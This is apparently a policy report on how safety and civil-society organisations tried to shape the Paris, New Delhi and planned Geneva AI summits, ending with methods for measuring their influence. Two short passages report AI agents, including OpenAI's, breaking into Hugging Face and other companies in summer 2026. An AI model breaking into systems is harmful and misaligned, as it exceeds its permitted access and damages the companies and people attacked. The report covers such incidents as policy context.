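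| Follow up the Seoul safety commitments | Dennis and colleagues; Bello | Partly met. Signatories "note the voluntary commitments launched there". | Not met. No company presented its framework in Paris. |
| Fix a schedule for the series and name hosts in good time | Dennis and colleagues; Bello | Not met. The text lists other "AI milestones", such as a summit in Kigali. | Partly met. France announced that India would host next, but no schedule followed. |
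| Secure senior American and Chinese participation | Dennis and colleagues | Partly met. China signed and the United States refused. | Met. Vice-President JD Vance and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing both came. |
| Persuade leading developers to accept independent checks | Bello | Not met. The text contains no commitment to outside checks. | Partly met, later. France's cyber security agency is preparing tests of AI products for outside auditors. |
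| Create national bodies to oversee AI by the end of 2025 | CFG | Not met. The text contains no such promise. | Partly met. France created an institute that evaluates AI but doesn't regulate it, and named authorities to enforce the AI Act. |
| Create a public-interest AI foundation with a fund for small models | Bello | Met. Founding members launched a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". | Met. France helped to found Current AI, which began with $400 million. |

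Only one request succeeded in both columns, and it is weak evidence of influence because AI in the public interest was already one of the summit's five tracks. Bello was probably encouraging France to carry out its own plan. The requests that would have constrained developers did worst.

Some of the marks are debatable. A stricter judge would call the Seoul request unmet, because "noting" a commitment is about the least that diplomats can do with it. However, many companies did publish their frameworks on time. GovAI's work with developers may have helped, though the developers had already promised to publish and other governments were watching. Vance's attendance met GovAI's request for senior American participation, but he said in his speech that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

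Some requests made more progress in Brussels than in Paris. Both Bello and GovAI's allies in Europe wanted governments to make the Seoul commitments firmer. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models are to write a safety framework, define levels of risk and decide in advance which levels they will accept. CeSIA and hundreds of others contributed to the drafting. The code falls short of CFG's proposal because companies still set their own thresholds, but unlike the Paris statement, it is connected to a law.

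### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain, which had set up two of the first safety institutes, declined to sign the summit statement. Their refusal looked like a serious setback for the summit series.

Vance's speech gives the best indication of American thinking. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American companies. A text about inclusive and sustainable AI, with a paragraph on global governance, was unlikely to appeal to his administration, and stronger language on extreme risks would probably not have changed that.

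A British government spokesperson made a different complaint, that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Dennis and colleagues had suggested in January that putting security on the main agenda would help keep the United States involved. In Britain's view, France gave security too little prominence. But Britain also wanted good relations with the new American government, and outsiders cannot tell how much that affected its decision.

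The Future of Life Institute had urged countries to reject the text because it was too weak on safety. Two countries then rejected it, but neither gave that reason, so the institute can hardly count their refusals as a success.

### A French institute with no building

On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, the French government announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. A government plan, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presents INESIA as a way of building public trust and as a first in Europe. Britain had opened its own institute in 2023, so INESIA was a first in Europe only if Britain is excluded.

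INESIA is a way for existing bodies to work together rather than a new organisation with its own legal status, as Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* makes fairly clear. Two parts of the state run it. One is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, and the other is the economy ministry's directorate for business. The members are:

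- ANSSI, the cyber security agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the testing laboratory;
- PEReN, a team of data specialists who help public bodies to regulate digital platforms.

These members had relevant experience. LNE (2025) counted more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, in fields such as language, images and robotics. Most of that work did not address the dangers of frontier models, which require different tests.

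INESIA took a year to publish a programme. Its plan for 2026 and 2027 contains eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*. Four support regulation, for instance by giving evaluation tools to the 16 or more national authorities that will enforce the AI Act and improving tests of software that detects AI-generated text, images and sound. Three concern what EU law calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. INESIA plans to examine these risks, test AI agents and strengthen France's place in the international network of safety institutes. LeMagIT observes that outsiders currently have to rely mostly on developers' judgements about whether a model could help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. INESIA wants to check those judgements, but it published no dates for its most important results.

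The institute's funding is hard to establish because its members have their own budgets. The largest sum that can be linked to its subject is the €13.5 million that LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports for an Inria programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems. That is about an eighth of the public money Institut Montaigne wanted in 2023, and Britain's institute has £66 million a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to France because the programme covers only one member's research.

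In July 2026 France and Germany agreed that their evaluation bodies would cooperate more closely. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* found no projects or money attached to the agreement, and still described INESIA as a "future" institute almost eighteen months after its launch. Access to models is another difficulty. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, said in November that evaluation would remain a utopia if developers refused to share certain information, according to Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*. He hoped that companies would have a reason to talk to Inria if France had good tests of its own. In Britain, companies had promised the institute access from the start.

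Several organisations could claim to have asked for something like INESIA. Institut Montaigne had proposed involving LNE in pre-release testing almost two years earlier. CeSIA said it was advising the government on a national evaluation body, which it expected LNE to set up. CFG, however, wanted a regulator, and INESIA is not one.

Earlier promises probably explain the decision better than the final weeks of lobbying, because some form of French evaluation body was already coming by then. France had endorsed the Seoul Declaration's support for safety institutes, and in November 2024 it became a founding member of the international network. Like Australia, it joined before it had a national institute under that name, though CFG already listed it among the countries with a safety institute or an equivalent.

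The government had another reason to create INESIA, which was that France needed technical help to enforce the AI Act. More of INESIA's first projects serve regulators than study systemic risks. The summit most likely explains the timing, because a host without an institute would have looked unprepared beside Britain and Japan. CeSIA may have influenced some details, but the final arrangement put defence officials and the economy ministry in charge, which differs from what CeSIA had described.

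### Why the result was poorer than at Bletchley

France's interests explain most of the difference. Pouget wrote in July 2024 that France had already given frontier risks a lower priority. That was more than three months before Donald Trump won the American election, so his victory cannot explain the choice of theme. The summit statement is also most specific on public-interest AI, energy and work, where the French programme was strongest.

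Trump's return made a poor situation worse, because it led the United States not to sign the statement and gave other governments a reason to avoid ambitious language on safety. GovAI was already lowering its expectations before he took office. The European Commission showed member states a draft on 14 January, six days before the inauguration. If France had wanted strong safety wording and dropped it to please Washington, the early drafts should contain that wording. Comparing them with the final text would be a good test of this explanation.

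The size of the guest list only partly explains why safety was left out in Paris. France invited about 90 countries, according to Dennis and colleagues, whereas 28 countries and the EU backed the Bletchley declaration. It is difficult to get so many governments to agree on precise wording. But they did accept specific work on AI's energy use and its effects on jobs, and France had chosen whom to invite.

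Safety organisations also started late. In Britain, CLTR was sending officials proposals in 2022, and the taskforce hired people who already worried about extreme risks. CeSIA was founded in the month that Bouverot's commission published its report, too late to affect it. The Future of Life Institute published its final recommendations on the day that EU member states finished voting on the statement. Its interim recommendations and CeSIA's meetings with regulators came early enough to matter, but neither organisation had a sympathiser like Ian Hogarth, whom Britain's prime minister had put in charge of the taskforce.

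Earlier work might have won some small concessions. France could have given companies an hour to present their safety frameworks without much affecting its other aims, and a well-connected organisation might have secured that with a few months' notice. More staff or better timing seems much less likely to have changed the theme. Institut Montaigne was well known, started early and argued that safety would help French competitiveness, but the government still chose to promote openness and investment.

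South Korea's example weakens any explanation based on national industry. It too had AI companies to promote, and it added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, yet sixteen developers made safety commitments in Seoul. One difference is that South Korea's co-host, Britain, wanted to continue the work begun at Bletchley, while France's co-chair, India, had its own priorities. Dennis and colleagues proposed joint hosting by one leading AI country and one other, mainly so that more countries could take part. Joint hosting could also keep safety on the agenda when one host has lost interest in it, as long as the other still cares about it.

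### Was the broader agenda a mistake?

Some people would say that safety organisations got less in Paris because they deserved less of the programme. Pouget pointed out that many governments are more afraid of missing AI's benefits than of losing control of it. A country with no frontier developer has more influence over jobs, schools and its own languages than over how OpenAI trains its models. Concentration of power is also a serious problem, and a safety rule so expensive that only three or four companies can comply may make it worse while reducing another danger.

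Pouget thought France still had to show that its concerns went beyond protecting Mistral, and to offer its own answer to misuse and loss of control instead of calling them hypothetical. Even GovAI saw benefits in the wider programme, such as bringing India into the summit series, though it feared that safety commitments would suffer.

A broad agenda need not have left safety organisations with less. Bello suggested that future summits have two tracks, one where countries with advanced AI and the main companies discuss general-purpose systems, and another where a larger group discusses public benefits. France could have done something similar within its five tracks. Discussing jobs and culture was reasonable, but it is hard to defend letting the deadline for the companies' Seoul promises pass with so little public scrutiny.

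Much of the detailed talk about safety took place at side events. CeSIA's round tables were an official side event, and a new association of researchers, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters that week. ANSSI also ran a crisis exercise in which specialists in AI and cyber security worked through an attack on an AI system. The exercise used a risk analysis that 19 countries had signed, according to ANSSI (2025). France was willing to work on AI risks that its security agencies already understood. A safety organisation might have got further by starting with those risks, although an AI system can be secure and still be dangerous.

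These events are hard to connect to later French policy. By late 2026 Macron was paying more attention to AI security, and he invited European researchers and practitioners to the Élysée on 9 November to discuss it, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company with French founders, and that break-in is a likelier cause of the meeting than a round table in early 2025. The side events may still have given officials some idea of whom to call. Sportisse said in November 2026 that few experts had foreseen how fast systemic risks would grow. Institut Montaigne had warned in April 2023 that AI's safety risks could increase rapidly and become a matter of national security.

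## What did organisations achieve in New Delhi, and what are they doing about Geneva?

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, moved even further from Bletchley's concerns at its own summit in February 2026. The organisers focused mainly on impact, meaning what AI does for people once it is built, and on access to the computing power, data and models that a country needs to build or adapt AI. One of the seven working groups dealt with "safe and trusted AI", while the others covered matters such as skills, inclusion, science and energy use.

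The theme suited India, which has few developers of frontier AI and an enormous number of potential users. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a report for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) by Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026), advised India to specialise in useful applications instead of joining a frontier-model race that "it need not win". The Indian government, like France's before it, also wanted investment. Companies announced more than $200 billion of it around the summit, according to Singh and colleagues.

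### Who could get close to the Indian government

ORF was the best-placed think tank. Between August 2025 and January 2026 it held 22 preparatory events, in cities including Cairo, Johannesburg, Geneva and Abu Dhabi. India's foreign ministry partnered on two of them, its UN mission in Geneva on a third and its Paris embassy on a fourth. Most covered development topics such as women's health, teaching and data centres' water use. A few touched on security, and a workshop in Cape Town discussed how to adopt AI safely on a large scale.

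Just before the summit, Yadav and colleagues at ORF, which ran the events, predicted that they would "contribute towards the Leaders' Declaration". ORF had picked themes to match the summit's, so the declaration would have resembled ORF's recommendations whether or not any official read them.

Specific proposals are a better test, because officials are less likely to have thought of them independently. The Cairo event produced proposals for a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund for poorer countries. Participants in Johannesburg wanted an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators. None of the three is among the outcomes that Singh and colleagues describe. Five of the events took place in January, when officials had probably already drafted much of the declaration. ORF clearly had access, but there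 is little evidence that it changed the declaration.

Carnegie India was a partner in two of the 22 events, including the Geneva discussion of cyber security with India's UN mission. Two months after the summit, its researchers published a mostly favourable assessment of the results. They know the subject well, but they were judging a process their own organisation had helped prepare.

Foreign safety groups were further from the organisers. Many of them met at AI Safety Connect, a gathering for people who work on the risks of advanced AI. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) names it as one of several events outside the main programme that have become more formal as the official summits have narrowed. Such gatherings are useful for meeting officials from several countries at once, but AI Safety Connect had no role in negotiating the declaration.

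### What reached the declaration and the company commitments

The New Delhi Declaration refers to "secure and trusted AI" where earlier declarations referred to "safety", and it links public trust to AI's possible benefits in health, farming and education. According to Singh and colleagues, it calls for a better understanding of AI security, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation. None of these would require a government to test a frontier model or a company to stop developing one.

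Mild wording helped India collect signatures. China and Russia endorsed the declaration, as did Britain and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement. Singh and colleagues rightly treat this as a diplomatic success. It is less encouraging for safety organisations, because it suggests that a host can get nearly everyone to sign by leaving out anything the leading AI countries might have to act on.

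Safety stayed on the agenda in the working group on safe and trusted AI, which proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing and deploying AI systems in poorer countries. This could fill a gap, since most tests of AI models are in English and safeguards can fail more often in languages with little training data. But it will need money and staff. Singh and colleagues worry that the Global AI Impact Commons, a similar platform for successful uses of AI, could end up neglected like many other international projects, and the AI Safety Commons faces the same risk.

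The thirteen companies that signed the New Delhi commitments, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. These promises fit India's theme closely and were not difficult for the largest developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people used their chatbots. The Seoul commitments at least called for companies to say when they would stop developing a model.

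India's main safety policies came before the New Delhi summit. The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, a day before France announced INESIA. The two countries co-chaired the Paris summit, which opened less than two weeks later, and the timing fits the idea that hosts want something to show. India designed its institute as a network of universities and research bodies, so domestic academics do much of the work. National guidelines on AI governance followed in November 2025. They rely mostly on existing laws, and a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them. Indian experts helped to write these policies or carry them out, which put them in a stronger position than any visiting organisation had in New Delhi in February.

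### Was it worth taking part?

New Delhi was the first summit in the series held in a developing country and the first that people could attend without a personal invitation. A Swiss government review found that rich countries had dominated the earlier summits and that few representatives of the global South had attended, apart from India's. New Delhi was a clear improvement in that respect.

Alanoca and Okolo report complaints from Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office. She said civil society groups at the summit were shut out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. She also said the dates kept some people away because they clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session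 of the last day.

Alanoca and Okolo would rather organisations attend, although some critics conclude that they should stay away because their presence makes an industry event look more representative than it is. Alanoca and Okolo argue that if nobody outside the industry is on stage, companies' claims go unanswered, such as when Sam Altman played down AI's energy use by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. They also think companies have been able to define words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation", and that when Altman supports regulation he means voluntary standards.

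Betsill and Corell's rule that attending environmental talks is not the same as influencing them seems to apply here too. More people from poorer countries took part than before, but there is little sign that they affected the declaration or the company commitments. An organisation with a small budget would probably have done better to approach Indian officials in the autumn of 2025 than to send a large team in February.

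### The campaign for red lines

One group of organisations tried to avoid depending on any single host. In September 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A red line is a use or ability of AI that governments would forbid whatever its benefits. Examples might be AI systems copying themselves without permission or controlling nuclear weapons. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the call at the United Nations. More than 70 organisations and 200 prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed it.

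The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, and a way to enforce them, by the end of 2026. The organisers hoped for a UN resolution by September of that year as a step towards this, and held a workshop in New Delhi to build support.

The proposal is easy to explain, and governments have accepted bans before, for instance on biological weapons. It also lets countries that disagree about most of AI policy agree on a few extreme cases. But a ban on "loss of control" means little until someone defines the term and decides how to test for it, who runs the tests and what happens to a developer whose model fails.

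*Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, a year after the campaign's launch, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Critics were already calling their three-point plan a sham solution. The campaign had spent a year encouraging leaders to speak up, so it may deserve some credit. However, AI agents had broken into outside companies that summer, which gave leaders a strong reason to call for oversight without being asked. Their appeal was also much less than a UN resolution, because it came from only 22 of the UN's 193 members and sought to oversee the technology rather than forbid parts of it.

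The idea has spread further than the demand for an agreement. *Extreme risks from AI*, published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), describes a session for legislators that the IPU, the world body of national parliaments, arranged with UNESCO and other partners. The session started from the view that some uses and abilities of AI are too dangerous ever to permit. The organisers' four areas of concern were cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Legislators who accept that list may later vote for a treaty, but a government has to propose one first, and Switzerland has so far been unwilling to use its summit for that purpose.

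### What Switzerland wants from its summit

Summit hosts are not chosen through a formal process, so Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, told other governments at Bletchley and again in Paris that Switzerland was interested in hosting. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) gives the reasons. The environment and communications department (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA) wrote this set of papers for the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government.

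In a June 2025 paper, the two departments listed five aims for the summit. It should showcase Swiss research, present Switzerland as a bridge between rival powers, and strengthen Geneva as a centre of diplomacy. It should also promote AI that serves the public and respects international law, and encourage Swiss companies to use the technology. The paper mentions discrimination, opaque decisions and misuse of personal data. The departments also accept that the risks of AI should be controlled, but none of the five aims mentions biological weapons or loss of control.

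UVEK and EDA feared that the UN's headquarters would move digital policy to New York, that Gulf and European cities would attract international bodies away from Geneva, and that American policy would shrink those that remained. A policy organisation could use this concern by proposing a permanent office for AI testing or standards in Geneva, which would serve an interest the government already has. Institut Montaigne tried this kind of argument in France, without success.

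By late 2026 the government had settled the following:

- The summit will take place at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, on 21 and 22 June 2027.
- Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe.
- Fabiola Gianotti is the government's delegate. Officials at the Federal Office of Communications lead the preparations, with help from the foreign ministry.
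- Switzerland will mainly invite ministers responsible for AI, and not presidents or prime ministers.
- The budget is almost CHF 6 million, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The Swiss departments estimate that Britain spent about CHF 43 million on Bletchley, roughly seven times what Switzerland expects to spend on Geneva. The Swiss figure is lower partly because ministers need less protection than heads of government. The departments admitted that a meeting of ministers would probably attract less attention. That matters to campaigners, who rely on the press, but much less to specialists who want a private meeting with the responsible official.

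A small budget also leaves work for outsiders. In 2025 the departments planned to pay only for the core summit and let others provide the surrounding events. Their first choice was the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency whose annual AI for Good meeting in Geneva attracts more than 5,000 people. The agency may do little for the groups that felt excluded in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo write that almost half of the speakers at its 2025 meeting came from technology companies, and that the organisers censored a talk by the researcher Abeba Birhane.

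### Who pays, and what is still open

The Federal Council had insisted that the summit need no extra federal money. The departments could cover about CHF 3.4 million, partly in staff time, and sought the remaining 2 million from outside funders. Cantons, companies, foundations, civil society bodies and universities soon promised 2.5 million and confirmed 1.75 million of it in writing.

Sponsors must have a sufficient link to Switzerland, and officials must treat all interested parties equally. The first requirement probably excludes most of the foreign foundations that fund work on extreme risks. It is less likely to exclude AI companies, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. The papers don't describe what sponsors receive in return. If they get speaking slots or see the programme early, the rule will unintentionally give industry an advantage over safety organisations.

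Much was still undecided in late 2026, including the guest list, the wording of the declaration and any new promises from companies. The Swiss government says it kept the two priorities broad so that the summit could respond to developments in AI. Organisations can register their own "Road to Geneva" meetings on the official website, which gives small groups at least a link to the process. If Switzerland follows a timetable like the one for Paris, an organisation that wants a particular sentence in the declaration should talk to officials in the spring.

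### The first consultations

The ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organisation that works on technology and conflict, reached those officials more than a year before the summit. On 1 April 2026 it held a roundtable with GenAI Zürich, which runs an annual conference on AI. Two of the three moderators were Swiss officials preparing the summit, Thomas Schneider of the communications office and Markus Reubi of the foreign ministry. The organisers also invited written comments and received 55. Their report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), was ready for a meeting in Bern twelve days after the roundtable.

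Contributors were tired of declarations and wanted a few things that people could use after the summit, such as templates for auditing AI systems, AI literacy courses and pilot projects. They were most interested in computing and software that a country can trust without depending on a handful of foreign companies, and in how AI affects security, humanitarian law and human rights, especially through autonomous weapons and surveillance. Extreme risks from frontier AI were not among the main findings, and the report advised Switzerland against trying to start a universal treaty process.

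This was an excellent way to gain access. Officials were asking what the summit should achieve before they had decided, and Schneider invited suggestions for outcomes that Switzerland was better placed than others to deliver. It is harder to say what the report changed. UVEK and EDA had already written in June 2025 that global rules should promote "both trust and innovation", so the August theme of innovation and trust may not have come from the report, although it resembles the report's emphasis on trusted, practical governance. The report is more likely to have influenced the Road to Geneva meetings, because several contributors had asked for preparatory events in different regions. However, India had done something similar, and Swiss officials could have taken the idea from there.

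Diplo, a Geneva organisation that trains diplomats in digital policy, is publishing information about the summit through its news service, Digital Watch. *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* publicised the consultation, and *2027 Geneva AI Summit* collects documents, events and the names of the main people involved. This coverage is unlikely to change a minister's mind, but a group with no Geneva office can use it to find out whom to approach.

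Extreme risks returned to the discussion in July, when the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in Mumbai, presented a proposed global compact on them in Geneva, with help from ICT4Peace and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, welcomed it on behalf of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which he directs, and said that AI was developing much faster than governments' ability to regulate it. The launch shows that concern about extreme risks isn't confined to London and California, even though it featured little in New Delhi's official programme.

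### The Swiss parliament asks for more

The strongest pressure on the Swiss government has come from its own parliament. On 2 October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber, presented a joint initiative. They said that being a good host was not enough. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that they wanted the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations.

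According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, their motions would instruct the government to press in Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on the models' capabilities and effects. The government would also have to support an international network that provides shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. Finally, it would have to strengthen Swiss work on technical infrastructure. The proposed minimum standards are close to what CFG unsuccessfully asked of France, but CFG also wanted limits based on computing power.

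The Federal Council said in November that it was ready to accept the motions, but gave no reason. A few days later, in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who helped to write them, claimed the credit. He said ministers hesitated at first, then became keen on the idea and began to speak more ambitiously in public. Andrey is not a neutral source, but the government did change its position, and few host governments have agreed to put extreme risks back on a summit's agenda after announcing a different theme.

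It is less clear how far ministers have moved. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that Rösti wants any regulation to be minimal so that it doesn't hold back innovation. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) describes this as a preference for weak rules. "Minimum standards" can mean requirements that every developer must meet, or as few rules as possible. A minister who favours the second meaning could accept the motions without changing his mind.

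In another motion, Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues wanted Switzerland to use the summit to begin work on a legally binding agreement about severe AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the Federal Council shared some of the concern but opposed the motion. The vaguer proposal therefore succeeded over the more demanding one, much as one would expect from the environmental talks. The red lines campaign's deadline of the end of 2026 also looks out of reach, since a neutral host with a long record in humanitarian law would not back even the start of negotiations.

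Nobody has shown that a policy organisation was behind the successful motions. Switzerland has specialist groups that could have helped, such as the think tank Pour Demain and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, but Andrey's column mentions no outside help. The break-ins of summer 2026 may explain much of the difference between the April consultation, where extreme risks were marginal, and the October motions. A draft of the motions with its author's name and date would help settle the matter. In late November the National Council had not yet voted. A Swiss motion binds the government only if both chambers pass it, so ministers may have to prepare much of the programme before they know whether the motions bind them.

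Industry has access to parliament through a new group on AI. About 30 members of both chambers formed the group, which will meet companies, researchers and others to learn how people use the technology. PCtipp's *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus* reports that its backers are the American software company Salesforce and swissAI, an association of AI users. They supply expertise, topics and examples but have no vote, and a consulting firm runs the secretariat. Other organisations can become backers, so a safety group could join and offer a briefing on model testing. This would cost much less than a campaign and might reach members who have never attended a meeting about extreme risks.

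### Is the United Nations a better place to try?

The AI summits now have a competitor with a firmer legal basis. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and a scientific panel to inform it. The first dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026. Rösti used it to call for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, meaning one that includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The Strategic Foresight Group launched its compact the same day, when many of the diplomats it wanted to reach would have been in the city.

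The UN suits organisations from countries that no summit host would think to invite. It will continue even if no government volunteers to host it, and a General Assembly resolution carries the authority of nearly every state. But its many members struggle to agree on anything precise, and the United States, where most frontier developers are based, rejects global governance of AI. A summit host can invite the few countries and companies that matter most for frontier AI and ask them for something specific, as Britain and South Korea did. A summit is therefore probably still the better place to address extreme risks, if the host is interested. The G20 under Britain's leadership may offer another opportunity.

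### Proposals to reform the summits

Some proposals concern who takes part. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help design Geneva's agenda, dates that suit people from every region, open discussions, and support for participants who can't afford one of the world's most expensive cities. The contributors to the April consultation asked officials to publish an account of how they choose participants and use the comments they receive. This would cost little and would give researchers some of the evidence that was missing in Paris and New Delhi, where outsiders can't tell which suggestions changed a draft.

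Others concern the programme. Bello's idea of a separate track for frontier AI fits Geneva's two priorities fairly well. A small meeting of the countries and companies that develop or test frontier models could discuss minimum standards while other ministers worked on access and skills. Poorer countries might see this as a return to Bletchley's closed guest list. Giving some of them seats on the frontier track would help, particularly those that have begun to test models.

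Andrey's proposal is the most ambitious. He wants Geneva to do for AI what Basel does for banking. The Basel Committee brings together central banks and banking supervisors, who agree on standards such as how much capital a bank must hold. The standards have no legal force of their own, but members write them into national law, which binds the banks, and check one another's progress. Andrey would also build an independent Swiss laboratory on the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, and other countries would accept the laboratory's findings.

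The summits' worst weakness is that each host can drop whatever the last one started, and a permanent committee would fix that. But the banking supervisors who began meeting in Basel already had power over banks, while most AI safety institutes can't compel a developer to do anything. A committee of these institutes could agree on excellent standards, but companies would only follow them voluntarily.

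## How can anyone tell whether an organisation made the difference?

Australia created a safety institute after Good Ancestors asked for one. Britain put "frontier" into its taskforce's name soon after GovAI researchers helped spread the term. The organisations may have caused these changes, but ministers had other reasons to act and were hearing similar advice from others.

Such overlap is common. Before the Paris summit, CFG wanted international risk thresholds, the Future of Life Institute wanted red lines, and the experts in the French consultation wanted clear thresholds for overseeing AI. If France had agreed, all three could have claimed credit. Officials know more about what changed their minds, but they rarely say, and a minister usually prefers to present a policy as her own idea.

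Organisations' own accounts can overstate or understate their influence. Donors like to hear about results, which encourages boasting. But boasting may embarrass the official who helped, and the row over the American superintelligence bill showed that visible influence gives opponents something to attack. Organisations may therefore leave some of their most effective advice out of their annual reports.

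### Three ways to measure influence

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorted political scientists' methods for measuring influence into three kinds. He defined influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. A claim of influence is therefore a claim about cause and effect, which is harder to prove than attendance or access.

Process tracing means reconstructing the steps between an organisation's work and a decision. Betsill and Corell's contributors used it to study environmental talks. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that a group of European industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty behind the EU's single market. Her evidence was that the industrialists had access to the main decision-makers, their ideas appeared in the decisions, and the timing fitted.

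Process tracing lets a researcher who knows one case well weigh several rival explanations, but it tends to underestimate influence. Lobbying often leaves no public record, and a strict researcher may take the lack of a document as evidence that there was no influence. For example, if nobody publishes the drafts of Britain's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, she might conclude that CLTR's comments changed nothing, even if they changed a great deal. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists and officials forget things and often have a stake in one version of events.

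A second method is to ask people which organisations had influence. Researchers survey the organisations themselves, their rivals or expert observers, and call the result attributed influence. This is much easier, and a well-informed insider can take account of a private phone call as well as a public campaign. But the answers measure an organisation's reputation for influence. Dür gives an example from European trade policy, where non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence. Expert observers may also repeat what they have read. An official who is asked today about the Bletchley summit has probably seen press reports about effective altruism, which may affect her answer.

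Researchers can also compare the outcome with what each group wanted, which political scientists call preference attainment. Schneider and Baltz did this for 15 European Commission proposals in four countries. They measured how far each government moved towards a group's position:

influence = |group's position − government's first position| − |group's position − government's final position|

Suppose a policy scale runs from 0, meaning no rules for frontier AI, to 100, meaning strict licensing. An organisation wants 90, and the government starts at 40 and finishes at 60. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30, so the organisation's score is 20.

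Preference attainment can detect secret lobbying because only the outcome matters. It also works for many decisions at once. When it is wrong, it usually overstates influence, since an organisation gets the same 20 points even if a cyber attack, not the organisation, changed the government's mind. One of Imane Bello's requests before the Paris summit was for a public-interest AI foundation. That request would count as a success even though France already had such plans.

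The score can also be too low. If industry would otherwise have pushed the government from 40 down to 20, an organisation that kept it at 40 has achieved something but scores zero. Safety groups might say this about the Paris statement, though nobody has shown that they prevented a worse one.

The amount of lobbying is also a poor measure of influence. Dür points out that the Commission anticipates how farmers will react to any reform of agricultural policy, so farm groups may get their way before they lobby. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) studies this problem using a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, including leaders of groups that hardly lobby. Large AI companies may benefit in the same way if a government wants their investment.

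Dür thought that combining methods could correct some of these errors. In one existing procedure, a researcher asks an organisation and other important participants about the organisation's influence, then checks their answers by process tracing. This takes a lot of work, and there is no obvious rule for what to conclude when the answers differ.

### How much should a piece of evidence count?

Researchers who use process tracing often distinguish two tests. A true claim should pass a hoop test. If an organisation says that its briefing changed a policy, for instance, officials must have received the briefing before they settled the policy. Failing this test badly damages the claim, but passing it proves little. A claim passes a smoking-gun test if there is evidence that nearly proves it, such as an internal memo that gives the briefing as the reason for the change. Not finding such a memo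 would mean little, because officials rarely write them and seldom publish them.

People easily mix these up. Participants in training workshops tended to do so, according to a methods report from EBA (2021), a Swedish body that evaluates foreign aid. This was one reason its author wanted to express the tests as probabilities.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief:

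odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that we think there is a 30% chance that a briefing changed a policy. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. We then find that the policy shares some of the briefing's wording, which we judge twice as likely if the briefing changed the policy as if it did not. The odds double to 0.86, a probability of about 46%, so the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

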